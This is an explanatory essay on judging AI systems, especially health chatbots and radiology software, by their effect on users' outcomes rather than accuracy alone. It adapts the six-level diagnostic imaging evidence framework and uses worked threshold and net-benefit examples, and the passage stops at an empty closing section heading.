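# Evaluating AI by Its Effects on Users' Outcomes: The Tiered Approach from Diagnostic Medicine

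## What an accuracy score leaves out

Outcome evaluation of AI studies whether people are better off for having used an AI system. Most AI testing measures only how often the system's answers are correct. Medical researchers faced the same gap decades ago with scans and laboratory tests, and they came to judge a test by tiers of evidence. The tiers run from the technical quality of the machine, through accuracy and the doctor's decisions, to the patient's health and the cost to society. They can also be applied to chatbots and other AI systems, though they fit imperfectly.

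A chatbot can recognize an emergency in a test and still fail to get a user with the same symptoms to hospital. For example, a tester might paste in a full case description, with a sudden and very severe headache, a stiff neck, discomfort in bright light, and the patient's age and history. The chatbot names bleeding around the brain as a possible cause and recommends emergency care, which is correct and scores a point. A worried person at home late at night with the same headache has to decide whether to go to hospital, and she doesn't know which of her symptoms matter. She types that her head is killing her after an awful week and asks if it could be stress. The chatbot agrees that stress is a common cause, suggests a dark room and painkillers, and mentions emergency care in its last line, and she goes to bed.

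In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar case among volunteers who acted out medical cases with 2024 chatbots. Two volunteers sent very similar descriptions of a brain bleed. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

An accuracy score measures whether an AI's answers are correct, not whether users are better off for having asked. Correct advice to go to the hospital changes nothing for someone who has already called a taxi there, and wrong advice to stay home does no harm to someone who disbelieves it and goes anyway. A marker can check correctness against a key, but measuring benefit requires comparing what happens when a person uses the AI with what would happen to the same person without it. Nobody can observe both, and most of the methods below exist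 to get around that.

### Testing the model alone

These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Developers compare the models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The model gets the whole task directly, with no real user taking part, so benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. But according to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a high score does not imply that the model's users will perform better on real tasks.

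A single accuracy figure leaves out a lot, even as a measure of answers. In an invented example, 1,000 people with bad headaches ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital, and 100 of them need to.

| | Needs hospital | Does not need hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advises hospital | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Chatbot advises staying home | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test identifies, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Overall accuracy is 810 of 1,000, or 81%. A program that always printed "stay home" would score higher, at 90%, but would miss everyone in danger. Of the 270 people in the table whom the chatbot sends to hospital, 90, or one in three, need to be there. That share is easy to confuse with the sensitivity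 of 90%.

The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. Ten people stay home with a dangerous condition, and 180 lose a night in a waiting room. Whether this chatbot does more good than harm depends on facts the table doesn't include: how many of the ten would have gone to the hospital without it, how many of the 270 take its advice to go, and what the hospital can do for those who arrive.

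### Testing people with the model

To find out what the AI changes, researchers need a control group that works with whatever people would use without it, such as web search or their own knowledge. The choice of control matters because a chatbot that improves on memory alone may add nothing to a good search engine. Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, describes control groups with basic internet access and no AI assistance. But search engines now have AI built in, and participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Anthropic, a large AI developer, has dealt with the problem of AI in search engines by specifying the online resources of 2023.

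A fair comparison also needs two groups that are alike. People who choose to consult a chatbot about their health may be younger, more anxious or further from a doctor than those who don't, and any of these traits could explain a difference in how they fare. A randomised trial assigns people to the AI or the control condition by chance, so these traits even out on average. Researchers then usually compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who had access to the AI but never opened it. This measures the effect of offering the AI, which a health service or school would want to know before buying it. The effect on people who actually use it can be much larger.

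Any trial covers only a sample of people, so a repeat would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The control group's odds of naming a relevant medical condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 1.76 times as many successes. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies above 1, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. With an interval from 0.8 to 3.9, it would have been unclear which group did better.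 The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, though, and doesn't show whether acted-out cases resemble real illness or whether newer models would do better.

The outcomes people care about may take months or years to appear, so trials often use a surrogate outcome, a quicker measure that stands in for the real one. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, give the example of using blood pressure after two months in place of strokes, heart disease and deaths. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but they are sometimes badly wrong. Irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors had reason to hope that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose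 extra beats the drugs did suppress. In the final count for two of the drugs, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

Answer accuracy is also a surrogate outcome, and a distant one. A correct answer makes a person healthier only if the reader understands it and uses it to decide on a treatment that works.

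In AI, such trials measure uplift, the change in what people achieve because they have the AI, compared with a control condition. Uplift can be zero or negative, as it was for naming medical conditions in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Because the word suggests an improvement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. Organisations also use "uplift" differently. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for the help an AI system might give people who want to cause harm, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

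### Why diagnostic tests are a useful comparison

A scan helps a patient indirectly, when it leads a doctor to a conclusion, the conclusion changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better than the old one would have. Similarly, a chatbot's answer is information, and its value depends on what someone does with it.

In medicine, a more accurate test can fail to improve patients' outcomes. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, discuss a trial of two ways to look for blood clots in the deep veins of the leg. One strategy repeated the ultrasound scan. The other added a blood test, followed by an X-ray examination of the veins if the blood test was positive and the ultrasound was not. The second strategy found 4% more clots, but patients in the two groups did equally well on follow-up. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were probably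 small ones in the calf that would have caused no trouble. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that even a test with 99% accuracy may leave patients no better off if there is no effective treatment for what it finds.

*Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* lists ways a new test can help patients without being more accurate than the old one: it may suit a wider group of people, be less invasive, or allow urgent treatment to start sooner. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is no more accurate than a nurse on a telephone line could still help people when no nurse is available. An accuracy score can therefore understate a benefit as well as overstate it, although most problems in practice have come from overstatement.

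*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* reviewed guidance from the agencies that advise health systems on which tests to pay for. It found that they share one principle: accuracy alone does not show that a test is effective, and the results must also change the patient's care in a way that changes health. But Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, write that imaging studies rarely get beyond technical quality and accuracy, because researchers assume that the treatment that follows will help. AI evaluators can use medicine's method for asking whether a tool improves outcomes, but even in medicine researchers seldom answer that question.

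Tests affect people directly as well as through the treatment they lead to. *The influence of medical testing on patients' health* describes how they can reassure people, frighten them or prompt them to live differently. The reassurance may be weaker than doctors and patients expect. Waite and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 14 randomised trials in which tests for symptoms with a low risk of serious illness did very little to reduce patients' anxiety. Direct effects probably matter more with chatbots, since some people come to them for the conversation itself, as company or comfort.

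### Where the comparison strains

A diagnostic test reports on one condition or a handful, and a trained person usually reads the result. A general-purpose chatbot has no such target, and the person reading its answer is very often a layperson with nobody to check it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) lists learning, work, decisions, relationships, health and emotional well-being among the things these systems now affect for millions of people. Sensitivity and specificity make sense for "does this person need a hospital?" but have no obvious meaning for "should I leave my job?", because no reference test exists to show which answer was right.

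People word their requests differently depending on which model they are using, and the model's replies change with the wording. A blood sample, by contrast, is the same whichever laboratory receives it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how this adaptation affects comparisons between two models. A benchmark gives both models the same prompts, while a live test randomly assigns users to one model or the other and measures, for instance, how often they copy the reply. The two methods can rank the models in opposite order.

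A test with real users may also fail to measure benefit if it counts usable replies. Suppose model A gives usable replies to 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while model B gives them to 96% and 60%. B scores higher on any shared set of prompts that includes both kinds. But suppose A's users learn not to send it hard requests. Out of every 100 requests, they send 90 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and get 81 + 5 = 86 usable replies. B's users send 50 of each and get 48 + 30 = 78. A scores higher in the live test, even though B's users got help with six times as many hard problems, which may well be the ones they cared about.

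People often use these models for longer tasks, in which the person and the model take many steps together. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues for testing them in that setting, and cites a comparison of 20 benchmark datasets for audio models in which no single benchmark correlated strongly with how the models did in live interaction. Unlike a medical scan, some systems also act by themselves. They send the message or book the appointment, and the user may see only the result. This leaves a person less opportunity, or none, to weigh the AI's advice before an error takes effect.

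These differences affect the measurements more than the underlying logic. An image or a paragraph still has to lead to action, and that action has to benefit the person. Evaluators need to define a correct answer, a better decision and a good outcome separately for each use.

### The six tiers in brief

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence for a scan in six levels. Success at a lower level is necessary for success higher up, on their account, but does not assure it. For AI, the levels become six tiers:

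1. Tier one, reliable operation, asks whether the system runs and gives consistent output under the conditions of use.
2. Tier two, answer accuracy, asks how often the system gives the correct answer when tested alone.
3. Tier three, user judgement, asks whether people reach better conclusions with the system than without it.
4. Tier four, user decision, asks whether people, or those acting for them, then do something different and better.
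5. Tier five, user outcome, asks whether the person ends up better off, for example in health, learning, income or well-being.
6. Tier six, societal effect, asks whether the gains justify the costs and the effects on others.

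## The six levels of evidence for a diagnostic test

The six levels go back to the arrival of CT, or computed tomography, which uses X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sectional images of the body. American hospitals began installing CT scanners in 1973. Less than four years later, hospitals and private clinics had at least 400 of them, at about half a million dollars each, and two Senate committees wanted to know what the scans achieved. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978) that the machines had spread before anyone completed well-designed studies of what the scans achieved. Researchers had shown that head scanners gave accurate diagnoses for 80 to 100% of patients, but they knew little about whether the scans changed treatment or improved health. Even so, the office judged that CT had been studied more thoroughly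 than most medical devices at the same stage.

Radiologists began working on this problem before CT scanners arrived. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) traces most later schemes to a committee that the American College of Radiology set up in 1972 under the physician Lee Lusted. The committee separated three effects of an X-ray examination: a change in the probability of a diagnosis, a change in the planned treatment, and an improvement in how the patient fared. It considered the effect on the patient the fullest measure, but also the slowest to appear. *Computed tomography cost and efficacy implications*, a paper from the early years of CT, describes long-term outcome as the most important criterion but one that requires carefully controlled studies over many years, so it proposes short-term measures such as accuracy and new diagnostic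 information.

Fryback and Thornbury, who had measured doctors' opinions for Lusted's committee in the early 1970s, published *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* in 1991, in a journal issue in Lusted's memory. The paper describes six levels of evidence. Level one is the quality of the image, and level two is the accuracy of its interpretation. The committee's three effects became levels three, four and five. Level six is the costs and benefits to society.

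### The levels applied to CT

| Level | Question | Typical measures | Usual study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Are the images good enough to read? | Resolution, contrast, repeatability | Laboratory measurements, repeat scans |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy efficacy | Do the readings separate people with the condition from people without it? | Sensitivity, specificity | Comparison with a reference standard in the same patients |
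| 3. Diagnostic thinking efficacy | Does the result change what the doctor believes? | Share of images that doctors find helpful, change in their estimated probabilities | Doctors' opinions before and after the result |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Does the result change the treatment? | Share of plans changed, procedures avoided | Doctors' plans before and after the result |
| 5. Patient outcome efficacy | Is the patient better off? | Survival, illness, quality of life | Randomised trial, or a model that combines other studies |
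| 6. Societal efficacy | Do the benefits justify the costs? | Cost for each year of healthy life gained | Economic evaluation |

Engineers can assess much of level one without a patient by scanning the same test object several times and checking that the images are sharp and consistent. Level two needs patients and a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the condition, such as surgery or a tissue sample. The accuracy figures for head scanners in the 1970s are level-two evidence. They measure the scanner and the radiologist together, because a person had to interpret each image.

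Level three evidence concerns how a test affects the thinking of the doctor who ordered it. In *Clinical efficacy of computed body tomography*, Wittenberg, Fineberg and colleagues (1978) asked the referring physicians of 184 patients what the CT scan had contributed. The physicians said it had improved their understanding of the diagnosis in 41% of patients.

A more exact method is to ask doctors for the probability of a diagnosis before and after they see the result. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this in 1972 and 1973 for urography, an X-ray examination of the kidneys and urinary tract. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a kidney tumour at 20% before the examination and 60% after it. The odds have risen sixfold, from 20:80 (0.25) to 60:40 (1.5). The Michigan group took the logarithm of this ratio so that a sixfold rise and a sixfold fall would count as shifts of the same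 size. This measures how far the doctor's opinion moved, whether or not it moved towards the correct diagnosis.

Wittenberg and colleagues also collected evidence for level four. The scan contributed to a change of treatment in 17% of patients and made the existing plan more precise in another 10%. In 43% it reassured the physician about the treatment already planned. Such figures depend on doctors saying what they would have done without the test, which they often find hard. The Michigan researchers had also wanted to study treatment plans, but the doctors balked at writing one for a patient with, say, blood in the urine who had not yet had a urogram.

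For level five, researchers would ideally assign patients at random to have the scan or not, then follow them through treatment. Where a trial is impractical, they can build a model that combines a test's accuracy with the known effects of treatment.

At level six, evaluators compare a test's benefits with its cost to everyone who pays for it. Americans spent about $300 million to $400 million on CT in 1976, and savings on older tests offset only part of that, because doctors ordered many more scans than they needed to replace those tests. Economists now often express the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as a fraction. A scan that adds $300 to the cost of each patient's care and gains an average of 0.01 quality-adjusted life years per patient costs $30,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

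The levels are now used well beyond imaging. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* applies them to sequencing a patient's genome. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, large American payers such as Medicare use them, among other frameworks, to decide which tests to cover. A manufacturer may have enough evidence on levels one and two to sell a test but not enough for these payers to cover it.

### Is each level necessary for the next?

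Success at a lower level does not assure success at a higher one, as Fryback and Thornbury claimed. In the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, for example, CT improved doctors' understanding more than twice as often as it contributed to a change of treatment.

The drop can be steeper. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) describes a re-examination of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients that found 87 missed lesions. Finding them the first time would definitely have changed the care of 15 patients and possibly that of 17 more. A reader who caught all 87 would have scored much better on accuracy but made no difference to treatment in most of these cases. The paper reports a similar result for an AI program that missed cancer in five tissue samples. In four cases another sample from the same patient showed the cancer,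 and in the fifth the doctors already knew of the disease and were monitoring it.

The lower levels are necessary at least when a test helps by guiding treatment, because an image that carries no information can improve treatment only by luck. So if a scanner gives a different picture each time, there is no point in paying for a trial of patient outcomes.

But a new test can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the old one. *Impact of computed tomography on the care of patients with suspected hydrocephalus* (1978) compared patients admitted before and after a hospital installed CT. Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain. One of the older tests for it was the pneumoencephalogram, an unpleasant examination in which doctors replaced some of the fluid around the brain with air before taking X-rays. After CT arrived, patients had significantly fewer of these examinations,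 and the average cost of the diagnostic work fell by 22%. Their treatment and their diagnoses at discharge were no different. The six levels can account for these benefits, since discomfort and harm from the test count at level five and savings at level six. But this requires "success" at level two to mean being accurate enough, rather than more accurate than the alternative.

Researchers don't always have to measure accuracy separately. If patients in a randomised trial live longer because they had a test, the test was accurate enough, whether or not anyone calculated its sensitivity. Lijmer and colleagues note that sometimes nobody can calculate it, because the condition has no accepted reference standard or because the new test may be better than the standard. If a new scan finds real tumours that the reference test misses, an accuracy study will count them as false alarms. Lijmer and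 colleagues conclude that accuracy studies are "neither sufficient nor always necessary" for showing that testing improves outcomes.

### Objections from within medicine

Evaluation of a diagnostic test tends to return to earlier levels, because engineers keep improving the equipment and doctors find new uses for it. When technology changes quickly, an accuracy study may also appear too late to influence decisions. Lijmer and colleagues, who found 19 schemes for evaluating tests in stages published between 1978 and 2007, reject the idea that a test should pass through the levels one at a time. Many people have read the levels that way, like the phases of drug testing, in which a company pays for a large trial only after smaller ones succeed.

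A test's accuracy varies with the people tested, so the results of an accuracy study may not hold for a different group. Walter, Thompson and colleagues explain in *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* (2019) that a test developed among people at high risk typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity among people at lower risk. A cancer test that moves from a specialist clinic to a family doctor's practice therefore needs new accuracy studies, even if the clinic has already run many trials. Walter and colleagues reviewed 16 evaluation frameworks and found that most did not include this return to earlier phases. They proposed a circular framework, in which a test that fails at one phase goes back to an earlier one, and perhaps to its designers.

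Lijmer and colleagues defend Fryback and Thornbury by noting that the two never proposed a sequence of phases, which later readers added. Despite the objection, the levels remain useful for sorting studies and seeing which kinds are missing.

The history of CT is an argument against making hospitals wait for proof at every level. Few doctors today would give it up, and waiting for outcome trials would have kept patients on older, more painful tests for years. But Lijmer and colleagues name other tests that spread early and disappointed, such as a hormone test for depression, a blood test for colon cancer and a radioactive scan for blood clots in the leg. They warn that early adoption can lead to wrong diagnoses, delays in the right treatment and unnecessary, sometimes dangerous, therapy. Nobody can be sure at first whether a new test will prove as useful as CT or disappoint, so the case for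 waiting depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how good the existing alternative is.

Another objection is that a level-five trial evaluates the treatment as much as the test, because it has to specify what doctors will do with each result. A scan that appears useless in one trial may prove useful ten years later, once there is a better drug. Doctors may also depart from the trial's protocol, or the protocol may differ from ordinary practice.

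These trials also need to be large, because a test usually changes care for only some of the people tested. If a scan changes treatment for one patient in ten, and only those patients can benefit, the average benefit across everyone scanned is a tenth of the average benefit among those patients. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people.

Patients never receive a test without whatever follows it, so a health service needs to know the combined effect of the test and what follows. Studies at levels three and four can help explain a disappointing trial. If doctors ignored correct results, training might help. If they acted on the results and patients still did no better, the problem is more likely to be the treatment.

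Those middle levels, however, are poor substitutes for patient outcomes. When doctors in a study don't change their minds after a scan, they may be right to ignore it or just stubborn, and the study can't show which. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* treats a changed plan as necessary for better health but not enough to infer it, so a researcher who relies on one must also justify assuming that the new plan is better for the patient.

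### Adapting the levels to AI software

By 2020, companies were selling radiologists dozens of AI programs that analyse medical images. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) adapted the six levels to sort the research on these programs, and split the first level in two. Level 1t covers technical efficacy, such as whether the software gives consistent output and how often it fails. Level 1c covers potential clinical efficacy, such as whether the output agrees with other methods or might predict something useful. For a program that measures brain volume, 1t would include getting the same volume from two scans on the same day, and 1c might include a correlation between that volume and memory loss.

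The AI version also moved the boundary between levels two and three. In 1991, level two described the accuracy of a radiologist's interpretation, and level three described the thinking of the doctor who had ordered the scan. In the AI version, level two describes the software running alone, and a comparison of radiologists working with and without it counts as level three. A program can therefore reach level three in a laboratory, with radiologists reading stored images, before any doctor has used its results to treat a patient.

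*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) added a seventh level, local efficacy. It illustrates the scheme with an imaginary AI system for stroke. The software has to process brain scans reliably and then find blocked arteries. If it speeds up diagnosis, doctors may perform more thrombectomies (clot removals), and patients may suffer less lasting brain damage. An economic evaluation then compares that gain with the cost.

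The seventh level, local efficacy, concerns whether the findings from the other six hold in a particular hospital, with its own patients, equipment and routines. A hospital will gain little from finding clots faster at night if nobody is available to remove them. Boverhof and colleagues recommend that hospitals estimate the effect on their own budget before buying a system and keep monitoring it afterwards. Local efficacy is more a check on the other six levels than a step above cost-effectiveness, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients can change the results at any of them.

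### What audits of commercial products found

Van Leeuwen and colleagues used their version of the levels to audit 100 AI products for radiology that carried the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in Europe. They searched the PubMed database and the companies' websites for peer-reviewed papers on each product, and asked the companies for more. They found no peer-reviewed papers for 64 of the 100 products.

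Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the audit for 173 products, using papers published up to March 2023. The 2023 column for papers covers only those not in the first audit.

| | 2020 audit | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence at levels three to six | 18% | 31% |
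| Papers | 237 | 421 |
| Papers on accuracy (level two) | 65% | 57% |
| Papers at levels three to six | 22% | 24% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

More products had evidence at the higher levels because researchers had published more papers of every kind, while the mix of papers changed little. The share on accuracy fell, though chance could explain the drop, and the share on technical and clinical feasibility (level one) rose from 23% to 30%. Prospective studies, which follow patients from the start instead of reusing stored images, remained uncommon. The 22% for 2020 comes from a recount of papers that van Leeuwen and colleagues had already classified, originally placing 27% at level three or higher. There is no sign of a shift towards the higher levels with either figure.

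Products seem to gain evidence with time on the market. Among the 85 products that appeared in both audits, the share with evidence at levels three to six rose from 20% to 43%. But those levels include studies of how well radiologists read images with the software, so the 43%, like the 31% for the whole market, is a poor measure of how many products have evidence that they improve health.

A missing paper doesn't show that a product is useless, either. European law requires companies to supply clinical evidence to get the CE mark, but the public cannot see it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think accuracy may be enough for software that only makes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise make. The 2023 audit also closed before the publication of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening.

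A newer audit, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), examined 16 products that analyse lung nodules, small spots on a scan that may be cancer. It found 60 papers published up to the start of 2025. Forty-two measured accuracy, 15 reached level three and one reached level four. None measured patient outcomes or costs to society, and six of the products had no papers. Germany already requires computer-assisted detection for all its lung screening scans.

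There is a similar gap in the United States. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, read the public summaries for 717 radiology devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by June 2024. According to the summaries, companies had tested only 56 of the devices (8%) with a person using them, although people use most of these devices in practice. The true number may be higher because some summaries disclose less than others.

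*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI devices, across all medical specialties, that had FDA authorisation by December 2025. The researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and in three of those trials the main outcome was one that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. They looked for registrations only through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some trials. Even if they missed nine out of ten, only about 30 devices, or 2% of the total, would have had a trial with that kind of main outcome.

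## How accuracy turns into benefit, worked out in numbers

A hospital that buys AI software can usually find out something about its accuracy but very little about its effect on patients, so it has to estimate the effect. It can do this using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The estimate is often far below the accuracy score.

### Information that changes nothing

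In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, on average, free information never makes a rational person's decision worse, and improves it only if some possible result would lead her to act differently. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version by a Polish logician in 1931, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes one in unpublished notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey made in the 1920s.

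The information lets a person choose the best action for each possible result, instead of one action to cover them all. She can't do worse with it, because she can always stick with the action she would have chosen without it. But she gains nothing if that action is the best one whatever the result.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a medical example. A man with typical angina (chest pain that comes on with exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment even if the chance were well below 76%, so the test can't affect what they do. The same test could be useful for a patient with a 30% chance of the disease, since an abnormal result would raise that chance to 67% and a normal one would lower it to 13%.

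Doctors order many tests that are unlikely to change the patient's care. Waite and colleagues cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them.

Good's proof assumes that the information costs nothing and that getting it doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates how the second assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that people respond rationally to what they learn, which a frightened patient or a tired doctor may not do.

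Accurate advice can do harm when people respond to it badly. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a doctor reads an X-ray that raises it to 33%. An AI reads the same X-ray and agrees. The doctor has learned very little, but if she counts the AI's answer as a second, independent piece of evidence, she will put the chance at about 69%. If the treatment is risky and makes sense only above 50%, she will give it by mistake.

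*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of double counting. In its model, the effect of AI advice equals the value of what the advice adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the loss from using the advice badly. A benchmark measures neither part, so a model can raise its score by getting better at things its users already know, which does little for them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people improved more when they worked with an AI that had more of the information they lacked.

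### The treatment threshold

Information changes a rational person's action only if it moves a probability across the point where acting becomes worthwhile. Suppose a woman has a bad headache, and going to hospital gains her 4 points if the condition is urgent and loses her 1 point, for a wasted night, if it isn't. At a 10% chance of an urgent condition, the average gain from going is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points and the average loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she should stay home. At 20%, the gain and the loss are both 0.8, so she should go if the chance is any higher.

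The physicians Pauker and Kassirer published the general formula in 1975:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Benefit here means how much better off treatment makes a person who has the disease, and harm means how much worse off it makes a person who doesn't. In the example, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

In the first table above, 33% of the people the invented chatbot sent to hospital needed to be there, compared with 1.4% of those it told to stay home. A threshold of 20% lies between these figures, so the chatbot's advice is worth following. But someone who faces a hospital bill she can't afford might count a needless visit as a loss of 3 points. Her threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 43%, which is higher than both figures, so on these numbers she should stay home whatever the chatbot advises. The advice doesn't benefit her, even though it is as accurate for her as for anyone else.

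Pauker and Kassirer extended the argument in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a test is worth doing only for patients whose probability of disease falls in a middle band. Doctors should neither test nor treat patients below the band, and should treat those above it without testing. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the band for the invented chatbot runs from about 5% to 67%. A person with an ordinary headache would fall below it, and a person with an obvious emergency would fall above it.

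The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, and the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, its benefit equals its harm for people whose risk is 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

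*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says that doctors seldom use the formula because its thresholds have looked implausibly different from the ones they act on. The thresholds may differ partly because doctors and patients don't give benefits and harms equal weight. The formula can also count the same event twice when the disease is itself the event that treatment should prevent, as with a second blood clot.

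### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to score whole tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The score is the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold))

Here n is the number of people tested. The last term sets how much a needless hospital visit counts against a needed one. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so four needless visits cancel out one needed visit. Out of 1,000 people, the invented chatbot sends 90 to hospital correctly and 180 needlessly. Its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.045, which is as good as sending 45 people who need to go and nobody else.

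The program that always printed "stay home" beat the chatbot on accuracy, but its net benefit is zero. Sending everyone to hospital has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125. For people with the 43% threshold, the exchange rate is three quarters and following the chatbot has a net benefit of −0.045, so they would do better to ignore it.

A test can also be useful despite poor sensitivity. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men who may need a prostate biopsy. Of these men, 10% have a dangerous cancer. The test detects only 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. If a doctor would accept ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, the threshold is 10% and the exchange rate is one ninth. The test then has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.090 ÷ 9 = 0.030, while a biopsy for every man has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 9 = 0. A doctor or patient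 more worried about missing a cancer would set a lower threshold, and a biopsy for every man could then have the higher net benefit.

Some common accuracy measures depend only on how well a model ranks people by risk. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all the model's predictions by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4%, and would probably decline the biopsy.

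Net benefit assumes that people act on the result. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, consider decision curve analysis most useful when a model's output leads directly to a clinical action. A chatbot's user may fail to follow its advice because they misunderstand it, don't believe it or can't get to the hospital.

### From 95% accuracy to one harm averted

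The following case and all its percentages are invented. A thousand people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and 100 of them have an urgent condition.

1. Users convey enough about their symptoms in 70% of cases, which leaves 70 people.
2. The chatbot is right in 95% of fully described cases, so 66.5 people get the correct advice to go to hospital.
3. Of these, 60% adopt the advice, or 39.9 people.
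4. Of those who adopt it, 90% carry it out, so about 36 people go.
5. Prompt care prevents serious harm in 20% of the people who go, which averts 7.2 harms.

Some of these 100 people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot. If 30 would have, prompt care would have averted 6 harms anyway. The chatbot therefore averts 1.2 additional harms per 1,000 users, so a trial would need a great many people to detect the effect.

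The developer could try to improve the result in several ways:

| Change | People who act | Harms averted | Gain over no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy rises from 95% to 99% | 37.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Adequate descriptions rise from 70% to 85% | 43.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Adoption rises from 60% to 80% | 47.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% eliminates four fifths of the model's errors but averts only 0.3 more harms, while raising adoption from 60% to 80% averts 2.4 more. Because accuracy was already high, the first change multiplies the number of people who act by only 99 ÷ 95, or 1.04, compared with 1.33 for the second. Even a perfect model would avert less than 0.4 more harms than the original. Accuracy would be the obvious place to start if the model were right only half the time.

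### Relaxing the assumptions

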